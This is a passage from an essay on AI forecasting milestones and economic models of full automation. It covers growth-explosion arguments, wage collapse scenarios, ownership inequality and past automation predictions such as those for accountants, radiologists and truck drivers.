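Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals by 2045. To meet that standard, AI would have to come up with both the theorems and the proofs, routinely and without help. By early 2026, AI systems had proved several open conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and proof-checking software had verified some of the proofs line by line. These results fall short of the standard because a person had posed the questions, and many of them had received little attention. But they do make 2045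 look like a very late date for meeting it.

The survey's harder milestone was solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven prize problems in 2000, and people have solved one. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI claimed a result on Navier–Stokes in 2026. If specialists accept a full solution by an AI, the milestone will have come more than twenty years before the researchers' even-chance date.

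A company's announcement isn't enough to establish that a problem has been solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so no claim from 2026 could have won one by December of that year. Software can check a proof much sooner if someone writes it in a formal language, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Partial results can also be mistaken for solutions. For example, the Riemann hypothesis says where certain zeros of a function lie, and a theorem that excludes them from a slightly larger region than before is progress but doesn't prove the hypothesis.

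Physical tasks, by contrast, have taken longer than predicted. The 2016 respondents gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022. Robots still could not do this by then, and the 2023 respondents expected it to take up to ten more years.

By 2026, a milestone that researchers expected in 2045 can have arrived early or still be open, but it can't yet be late, so every long-range forecast that has already been settled will have been too cautious. Milestones that were due by now are a fairer test, because they could have gone either way. Among these, the essay milestone arrived early, but the laundry milestone was late. The olympiad question is also fair, because forecasters gave a probability for 2025 itself, but a single event with a low probability does sometimes happen.

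### From a gold medal to every task

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date is the date of the last task to fall:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Early success on narrow milestones is weak evidence of when AI will master every task, unless those milestones were among the last that people expected. Suppose there are only four tasks, which forecasters expect AI to master in 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2047. If AI masters the first three ten years early and the fourth on time, the forecasters will have made three large errors, but the date for all four will still be 2047. If the fourth takes until 2060, the overall date will be 13 years late, however early AI masters the others.

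The 2023 survey respondents thought solving a famous open problem in mathematics was so hard that they dated it even later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This made research mathematics one of the main candidates for the last task AI would master. If AI solves such problems in the 2020s, it is reasonable to move the overall date somewhat earlier. Most of the remaining candidates are tasks like surgery and house wiring, where far fewer milestones have arrived earlier than predicted.

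Errors about one ability would carry over more directly to others if they had a common cause. The same general-purpose models write essays, write software and prove theorems, so a forecaster who underestimated one of these abilities was likely to underestimate the others. If those models can also do the research that robots need, forecasters who were too cautious about mathematics in 2023 were probably too cautious about plumbing. But if robots are held back by hardware and a shortage of data on physical movement, the two errors are largely unrelated.

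The laundry forecast is a small piece of evidence for the second view, but an old one. Robots missed the 2022 date before language models could do much research. A better test would be whether robots now reach their milestones ahead of the dates researchers gave in 2023, starting with those due before 2035.

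## Economic growth if every task can be automated

Economists model automation by assuming that machines can do some share of all tasks, then calculating how much the economy would produce. In these models, most of the gain in output comes from automating the last tasks that machines learn to do. Those tasks will also determine when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives.

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira published a simple task-based model, in which making anything takes many tasks, each done by either people or machines. He assumed that more of one task can fairly easily make up for less of another. If technology improves at a rate g and machines do a share a of the tasks, income per person in his model grows at g/(1 − a) in the long run. With g at 1% a year, income per person grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do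 nine tenths.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that machines took over more and more tasks during the twentieth century, yet US growth stayed roughly constant, and so did the share of income going to the owners of capital. This doesn't fit Zeira's model, so they keep its tasks but make them poor substitutes for one another.

### Almost all tasks, and all of them

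The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one task becomes 10% dearer than the rest, firms cut their relative use of it by only about 5%. A restaurant that loses its cook can't make up for it by hiring more waiters. With that elasticity, and leaving out general improvements in technology, the equation from Aghion and colleagues becomes

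Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

Here Y is output, K is the quantity of machines, L is the quantity of labour and b is the share of tasks that machines do. In an automated task, one unit of K does as much work as one unit of L would.

The squares come from spreading machines and people evenly over their tasks. Each automated task gets K/b machines, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) people. Output is the harmonic mean of these amounts, an average that small values lower sharply.

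L = 1 represents the whole workforce, so people without machines produce an output of 1. If machines are unlimited, the first term disappears and output reaches its cap of 1/(1 − b)². The table shows how close output comes to that cap with a finite number of machines.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output with K = 100 | Output with K = 10,000 | Output with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
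| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 99% | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | No limit |

When machines do half the tasks, output can at most quadruple. It doubles once because the automated half no longer holds production back, and doubles again because everybody now works on the other half. A hundred times more machines then adds almost nothing. At 99% the economy is vastly richer, but it still stops growing once it has enough machines. Only in the last row does output keep rising with every machine. (With K = 100, the last row is slightly worse than the one above it, because people do nothing in it.)

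Economists call the tasks that still need people "weak links" because they limit output however well the other tasks are done. The surveys' definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) exempts roles such as juror, so an economy could reach FAOL and still have weak links that limit its output.

The cap rises as more tasks are automated. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the cap rises by about 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then be steady for centuries, with automation approaching 100% but never reaching it. If machines instead take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, most of the growth comes near the end. Going from 50% to 51% automation raises the cap by 4%, while going from 98% to 99% quadruples it.

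All these numbers depend on the elasticity, which is hard to measure because categories of work are loosely defined. There is a cap only if the elasticity σ is below 1, and it equals 1/(1 − b) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). If machines do 90% of the tasks (b = 0.9), the cap is 27 at an elasticity of 0.3, 100 at 0.5 and 10,000 at 0.75.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the US economy. At 90% automation, those values put the cap anywhere from 66 to about 50 million. The estimates also concern capital and labour as a whole, not individual tasks, so the model shows that weak links matter but cannot be used to determine how much.

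### Machines that build machines

Once machines can do every task, output Y is proportional to the stock of machines K, so Y = AK, where A is what one unit of machinery produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output in new machines and a share δ of the old ones wears out each year, output and the stock of machines both grow at the rate sA − δ.

This growth need not be fast. Suppose machinery is worth 2.5 years of output, so that A is 0.4, and the economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its machines a year. These are ordinary values for a modern economy. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. For the economy to grow by 35% a year with the same rates of investment and loss, each machine would have to produce output equal to its own value every six months.

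Once every task is automated, improvements in technology (A) raise the growth rate permanently, which they don't do today. If A improves by 2% a year, growth starts at 5%, reaches 13% after 35 years and 29% after 70. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth keeps rising but is finite at every date. They think Kurzweil's 2045 Singularity is of this type.

A Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a fixed date, can happen if machines also do all the research. In a simplified version, technology improves according to

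dA/dt = cA^(1+φ)

where c sets the initial pace and φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier. Set A to 1 at the start, c to 0.02 and φ to 0.5. Technology improves by 2% in the first year, is 4 times as good after 50 years and 100 times as good after 90, and becomes infinite after 100. With φ at −0.5 it takes the whole century to become 4 times as good, and progress has slowed to 1% a year.

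Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before that date. Much of the evidence also suggests that discoveries are getting harder, which points to a negative φ. But in this example people still produce all the goods. The first argument for explosive growth is that if machines do both the research and the production, growth can explode even when discoveries get harder.

### The case for growth of 30% a year

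Erdil and Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a year. They use an estimate from US data which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If AI can replace both workers and researchers, money can buy more of everything that production needs. Doubling the machines doubles output, and the extra research multiplies it by 1.25, so twice the inputs give 2.5 times the output. Each round of investment then pays for a proportionally larger one. The argument still holds if doubling the machines alone less than doubles output, as long as it raises output by more than about 60%.

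Their second argument needs no progress in technology, only cheap AI workers. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a brain and the chip prices of 2023, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. In their model, growth passes 30% a year if

cost per worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At $15,000 it has to invest about 20%, which is a normal rate. Allowing for chips that wear out quickly roughly doubles that, to a rate that some East Asian countries have reached.

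The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the cost per worker would be $115,000 and the economy would have to invest 83% of its output. They expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, which is reasonable, but for physical work the argument depends on that happening. The argument also requires software as efficient as a brain. If each AI worker needed 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure, they concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though chips keep getting cheaper.

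The third argument doesn't need full automation. If machines do 90% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output can rise 100-fold. Spread evenly over 17 years, that is growth of more than 30% a year, but over 40 years it is only 12% a year. Explosive growth would therefore depend on how quickly firms adopted the machines and whether there were enough of them. By the paper's estimate, all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million human-level AI workers.

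Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They caution against high confidence in this forecast because it relies on economic models in conditions far from any in which the models have been tested.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI investment, automation and economic output affect one another. Investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and lets companies run more copies of it. This raises output, some of which is invested in more chips. An imaginary planner chooses investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. The planner knows how AI will develop unless the user switches on uncertainty.

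*GATE* produces yearly paths for growth, consumption, investment, computing power and the share of tasks automated. Growth can accelerate sharply in these paths, but they aren't a single forecast, because users set the difficulty of full automation, how well tasks substitute for each other and how costly it is to build capacity quickly. *GATE* leaves out shortages of training data and treats tasks as if they differed only in the computing power they require, so it can't represent a case where AI masters office work but robots remain clumsy for reasons unrelated to computing. It also omits productivity growth from sources other than AI, which would tend to make its growth figures too low.

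### Six tests on American data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, revised for journal publication in 2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that explosive growth was already approaching. The outcome in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If the elasticity is above 1, computers take over a growing share of production and growth accelerates. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, even spectacular progress in computing eventually stops increasing growth.

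He listed what should happen in the first case and compared it with US data up to about 2015.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity near 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | A peak in the 1950s, and 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
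| Capital grows ever faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output | Negative |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | A rising share, though not recently for computers themselves | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No broad sign of it | Negative |

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends and found that growth in his model would take about a century or more to reach 20% a year.

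A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. The commenter still considered them some evidence against an early singularity, and thought economic arguments of this kind would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%.

A deeper problem is that the tests are designed to detect a gradual takeover by the kinds of computers that already existed. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in 2015 depended on machines that could do only some jobs. A machine that can do every task is a perfect substitute for a person, whatever the elasticity was beforehand. The tests are good evidence that no growth explosion had begun by 2015, but they can't show much about the effects of a technology that did not exist then.

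### How weak links slow the acceleration

The strongest recent case against a quick explosion in growth is *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), a draft whose numbers may still change. Using an elasticity of 0.3, they estimate how much output would rise if AI did some tasks with unlimited productivity. Unlimited productivity in software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by 2% or less. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 18%.

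Those gains are far smaller than the 100-fold increase in Erdil and Besiroglu, although both papers use nearly the same model. Erdil and Besiroglu automate 90% of tasks instead of a third and assume a higher elasticity. They also move all workers into the remaining tasks, whereas the 18% figure leaves displaced workers idle. If those workers moved into the other jobs and were equally good at them, the gain from an AI that does all office work perfectly would still be only about 48%, so most of the disagreement comes from the share of tasks automated and the elasticity.

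Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with automation in both production and research. They base the pace of automation on estimates of which tasks machines have taken over since 1950 and how fast machines improve at them. In US private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If this continues, automation and research speed each other up, but growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

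In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The historical estimate is weakly supported because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each year, a step they call heroic. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the gap shrinks from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1. The slow acceleration in the first simulation is therefore plausible, but it has not been measured.

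In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because they think automation will come earlier than even the faster simulation allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Jones (2026) replies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links, so rapid progress on some tasks isn't enough. For example, people still have to choose which hypothesis to test, however fast a computer does the calculations.

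That reply is convincing about AI that is brilliant at some things and poor at others, but it doesn't rebut the view that AI will become good at everything within a few years, because the weak links would then disappear too. The two sides mostly agree about the economics of full automation and disagree about whether the last tasks will take years or generations to automate.

### Energy, land, experiments and law

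An economy without workers would still need energy and space. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. Without gains in efficiency, output could therefore grow a bit less than 100-fold before land ran out, which would allow about 16 years of explosive growth at 30% a year.

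Greater efficiency could make limited inputs such as energy go further. Nordhaus is sceptical of explosive growth but doesn't think physics rules it out. He estimates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. But computing may be unusual. Aghion and colleagues note that power stations have become only modestly more efficient over the same period, and that the laws of thermodynamics leave them little room to improve. If one essential input can't be improved much, it limits output just as a task that only people can do would.

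The time needed for construction also limits growth. China's economy grew about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, with peaks near 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that peak rate isn't far-fetched if AI helps to build the factories. But China was copying technology that already existed elsewhere, which a world economy at the technological frontier couldn't do.

Even a very capable AI researcher would face delays, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. AI could run many trials at once and use simulations to avoid some of them, so these delays would slow progress without necessarily stopping it. There may also be fewer good ideas left to find. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing in a pond, where a better fisherman doesn't increase the number of fish.

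Governments could create weak links by requiring a human doctor or judge. If the law reserved a quarter of all tasks for people and the elasticity were one third, unlimited machines could raise output only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this might prevent explosive growth, but they doubt that restrictions would last, since a country that lifted them could become far richer and stronger than others. They cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

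The British example shows that it is hard to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad. It is less useful for judging rules about who may practise medicine, because Britain never tried to stop its own mills from using the machines. A country can enforce licensing rules at home for a long time, even if they slow its growth.

### Where the models get their dates

These models describe what would follow if machines could do every task. They provide no evidence that machines will be able to by 2045, or ever, so someone who thinks full automation is two centuries away can accept all the equations above.

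Some of the simulations produce dates, but these are illustrations rather than forecasts of full automation. The faster simulation by Jones and Tonetti, for example, gives a date shortly before 2060. To illustrate different possibilities, they set the share of tasks that machines can never do at 3%, at zero or at a negative value, which guarantees full automation. Past data can't show which value is right. In their slower simulation, all three versions follow almost the same path for 75 years.

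*GATE* calculates the date of full automation from the user's assumption about how much computing power full automation requires. Its method draws partly on Cotra's work, and the requirement is as uncertain as it was in her biological anchors. A low assumption produces an early date, and the economic half of the model can't test whether the assumption is right.

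## Wages and ownership if every task can be automated

Full automation makes the economy far richer in these models, but that alone doesn't determine what workers earn. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker about as much as one more worker would add to output. In the output formula above, with an elasticity of 0.5, that amount is

w = Y²(1 − b)²/L²

The symbols mean the same as before. The table shows what happens as the share of tasks that machines can do (b) rises. The workforce (L) is 1, and there are 10 units of machinery (K = 10) except in the last column, which shows the wage with 100 units.

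| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, K = 10 | Wage, K = 10 | Labour share, K = 10 | Wage, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 3.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 10 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 11% | 30 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% | 1 |

In the last row people work alongside the machines on the same tasks, so output is simply K + L.

By the time machines do half the tasks, wages have more than tripled. The remaining tasks limit total output, so an extra worker is worth a lot. But automation also crowds workers into those tasks. Once machines do more than 70% of tasks, the crowding outweighs the benefit and wages fall. At about 91%, workers are no longer scarce. An extra worker then adds no more than an extra machine would and earns no more than the machine costs to hire, even though machines still can't do the other 9% of tasks.

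A larger stock of machines raises the peak wage and delays its fall. If automation goes from 70% to 90% while the stock stays at 10 machines, the wage drops from 4.7 to 1.2. Keeping the wage at 4.7 would take about 22 machines, and with 100 the wage rises to 30. But at full automation the wage is 1 with any number of machines. Pay could therefore rise for decades and still collapse at the end, and the drop would be larger with more machines.

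### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use nearly the same model but let automation and the stock of machines change over time. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines master harder and harder tasks at an exponential pace. If there is a hardest task that people can do, machines eventually reach it and pay collapses, however much people save. If some tasks always stay out of reach, pay may rise for ever. The paper simulates four scenarios:

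- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, as in the steady-growth case described earlier, and wages nearly keep up with output.
- **Baseline AGI.** Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before that date.
- **Aggressive AGI.** Full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- **A bout of automation.** Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

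The simulations' figures of 20 and five years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so they are not evidence about timing. The simulations show how far wages could fall. The paper's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which drops by nearly two thirds to 0.5 after the collapse.

If some tasks always remain unautomated, the outcome depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With Korinek and Suh's settings, the stock of machines eventually grows by 18% a year. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, pay collapses. At rates between 9% and 18%, pay grows more slowly than output, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Suh write that the share rises towards 100% in this range, which looks like a slip. Below 9%, faster automation makes pay grow faster.

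Those thresholds are high because people in the model end up saving 56% of output. If they saved a more ordinary 25%, with the same settings otherwise, the stock of machines would grow only 2.5% a year, and wages would collapse whenever automation took over more than 2.5% of the remaining tasks a year. Rapid progress in AI could therefore push wages down long before machines can do everything.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. Adding a raw material in fixed supply that earns 10% of income makes wages peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. Automating research raises the wage after the collapse, because better technology increases what a person and a machine can each produce. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, so the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

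They also consider a government that slows automation to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, the government steps in around year 14, and wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all the output it could have had.

### Paying people what their replacement costs

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that every task is essential. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. Work is "supplementary" if growth can continue with a fixed amount of it, as may be true of hospitality or literature. Once AI can do all work and computing power keeps expanding, machines take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't expand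 it fast enough. People may still do some supplementary work.

In this economy, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Suppose replacing an accountant takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and this much computing rents for $2 an hour. No firm will then pay an accountant more than $2 an hour. The cap also applies to supplementary work, which people still do only because they charge less than the computing would cost.

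Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation because it isn't important enough to replace, but he calls this an intriguing possibility for "much of today's work". It offers workers limited comfort, because those jobs would survive by being cheap.

Labour's share of income can't exceed the share of all computing power that human brains provide. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second, the world's eight billion people together perform roughly 10²⁵. Restrepo cites an estimate of 10²¹ for all existing computers, so the limit has little effect yet. After about 13 doublings of their computing power, machines would match people, and labour's share could be at most half. After another seven doublings, it could be at most about 1%.

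In both papers, pay ends up at the cost of the equivalent machine, and labour's share of income goes to zero as machines multiply. Their results on whether workers lose also seem compatible. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least that much. His "before" is an economy with no computing, in which labour is the only input. Korinek and Suh's final wage also equals the wage with no automation. Both results allow pay to fall far below its level just before full automation, as it does in the table, where it rises from 1 to 4.7 and then falls back to 1.

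Restrepo's proof also covers only total pay, so some workers can lose while others gain. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total pay rises along the way. If computing power is plentiful and automation is held back by a lack of better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a profession's pay.

### Comparative advantage, human company and new jobs

People who doubt that AI could ruin wages often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the AI could write two reports but the person could write only half of one, so the person should cook.

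The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't determine how much people are paid. The AI could cook the two meals that take the person an hour in a twenty-fifth of an hour. The person's hour is therefore worth up to $20 if the AI rents for $500 an hour, but only up to 40 cents if it rents for $10. There is still a gain from trade at the lower price, but nobody can live on 40 cents an hour. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to horses, which people still keep for entertainment, though in far smaller numbers than before cars.

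Restrepo adds that the textbook example of trade, in which two countries each specialise in one good, no longer holds when one country has vastly more resources than the other. The larger country then makes both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the smaller one has to sell.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These odds are the author's guesses, but the essay gives reasons to expect wages to fall. If AI workers multiply much faster than roads and factories, each worker has less to work with, which lowers wages. In the longer run, land and energy run short even if people build enough of everything else.

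The long-run effect on wages may be weak for a long time. In the essay's formula, multiplying both workers and machinery by m multiplies wages by m^(−c), where c is the share of income that goes to natural resources. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts that share at around 5%. A thousandfold expansion would then lower wages by 29%, which a fairly modest improvement in technology could offset. But the share probably won't stay at 5% once solar panels and robot factories cover much of the land. Before 2045, the main danger to wages is the one described in the other argument, that AI workers outnumber the equipment.

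A better reassurance is that people may want other people to do certain things for them. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector", services in which the human provider is part of the value, as one thing that might stay scarce. If people always spent 10% of their income on such services, labour's share of income could never fall below 10%. If that share fell from today's 60% to 10%, average pay would return to its current level once output per person had grown sixfold, and would rise further as output kept growing.

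The outcome depends on whether the 10% lasts as machine-made alternatives get cheaper and better. Restrepo doubts it will, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI copy of the world's best therapists were available at any hour. Many people would still want a human priest or judge, but those jobs employ few people. Of the reassurances discussed here, only a preference for human company could keep pay growing with the economy, and nobody has measured how strong that preference would be.

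The historical argument is that new jobs have always appeared. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, observes that new human tasks seem to have grown faster than machines have replaced old ones. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for chatbots is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, and reading and judging the result. A machine that already has all those abilities can do the new job as soon as it appears. Throughout the historical record, machines lacked most of these abilities.

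### Who owns the machines

When most income goes to the owners of machines, a household's income depends on how much of the machinery it owns. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%. The next table applies those proportions to the earlier economy with K = 10, assuming everyone earns the same wage.

| Group, by wealth | Share of machines | Income per person, half of tasks automated | Income per person, all tasks automated |
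|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 21 | 541 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.7 | 44 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Poorest half | 1% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 3.6 | 11 |

Average income triples, yet nine people in ten become poorer. With equal ownership everybody would get 11.

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, argue that such a gap would keep widening. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools were of little use without more workers to use them, so accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages, which counteracted the concentration of wealth. They think this effect will disappear once robots can use the tools.

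Differences in saving then compound. If capital returns 10% a year, a family that saves 80% of its income grows its fortune by 8% a year, while one that saves 40% grows its fortune by 4%. If the two fortunes start out equal, the first is nearly seven times as large as the second after 50 years. The rich may also have better investments to choose from, because most people can't buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

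In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) criticises Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The argument about human-made services could undermine the first claim. Trammell and Patel answer that labour's share can go to zero even if some jobs stay human, as long as people don't shift their spending towards those jobs when machine-made goods become plentiful. That is reasonable, but whether people would shift their spending is the most important question, and Trammell and Patel assume they wouldn't. They have since qualified the second claim, accepting that taxes on consumption could also equalise what people have after tax.

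A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay raises a more basic objection, that AI systems may end up owning the capital themselves. New kinds of assets would appear quickly, and AIs would understand them better than human investors could. Today's shareholders would then lose their position too, making a forecast about their heirs irrelevant.

### Universal income, taxes and public shares

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would be easily affordable in a fully automated economy. In the table above, a 22% tax on income from machines, shared equally, leaves the poorest half with what they had when half the tasks were automated, and the next 40% with more than they had then. Keeping the payments going is the harder problem, because people living on them would have no labor to withhold, as workers do when they strike.

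Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this, partly because ordinary people might still have the power to do great damage. The same commenter finds this unconvincing, because a government that runs on machines has little to fear from a biological weapon. If the government did feel threatened by its people, the commenter argues, it would have a reason to reduce their number or control them more closely.

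The money for a basic income would have to come largely from capital. Taxing capital discourages saving, and the loss of saving does more harm after full automation because saving then determines the growth rate. With the ordinary values used earlier for an economy that runs on machines alone, a fall in the investment rate from 20% to 17.5% permanently cuts growth from 3% to 2% a year. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances most heavily, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

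Owners can also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new investment in whichever taxes less. The low-tax country ends up with twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or a year at most at a 100% return. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. Land can't move, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is the same 5% or so of income.

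Public ownership avoids the need to tax private owners. The state could hold shares in companies for its citizens and pay out the dividends, or it could own the computing power, which Restrepo suggests treating as a public resource like land. Trammell and Patel point out that even an economy in which the state owned everything wouldn't need central planning, because AI-run firms could still compete. But they object that whoever controlled the state would then control all production, when the state no longer needed its citizens' work.

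None of these measures helps people in countries with few machines unless richer countries share the proceeds. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment for low-wage workers to use. When labour is no longer scarce, they can't catch up this way, and Trammell and Patel expect each country's income to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

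## What has been automated so far and what economists expect

Economists can't yet check their models of full automation against a real case, because no major industry runs without workers. Farming has come closest, but the change took a century. It employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, while producing far more food. More recent evidence comes from predictions about particular jobs and from surveys of how firms use AI.

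### Accountants, radiologists and truck drivers

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements and nine features of each job, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

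Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs could be automated and said they weren't predicting how many would actually disappear. Some of the jobs they rated as risky have grown. They put the probability that accounting and auditing jobs could be automated at 94%, but the number of accountants and auditors in the US rose from about 1.1 million in 2013 to about 1.4 million in 2023. Telemarketing jobs, which they rated at 99%, have fallen by more than half.

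The ranking of jobs by automation risk has proved inaccurate so far. Software developers and writers scored about 4%, while restaurant cooks scored 96% and roofers 90%. AI now writes a lot of software and prose, while people still do nearly all the cooking and roofing. Today's lists of the jobs most exposed to AI could be wrong in the same way.

Treating each occupation as a single unit also inflated the total. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise in 2016 using survey data on what individual workers do, and put only 9% of US jobs at high risk. Accountants with the same job title can do quite different work, and many spend part of the week on tasks that computers of the time couldn't do.

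In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Both dates have passed. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

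In October 2016 a self-driving truck built by the start-up Otto carried beer for about 120 miles across Colorado with nobody in the driver's seat. Two months later White House economists estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs, over half of them in heavy trucking, though they gave no date. Uber, which had bought Otto, closed its truck programme in 2018. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

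### The rest of a radiologist's day

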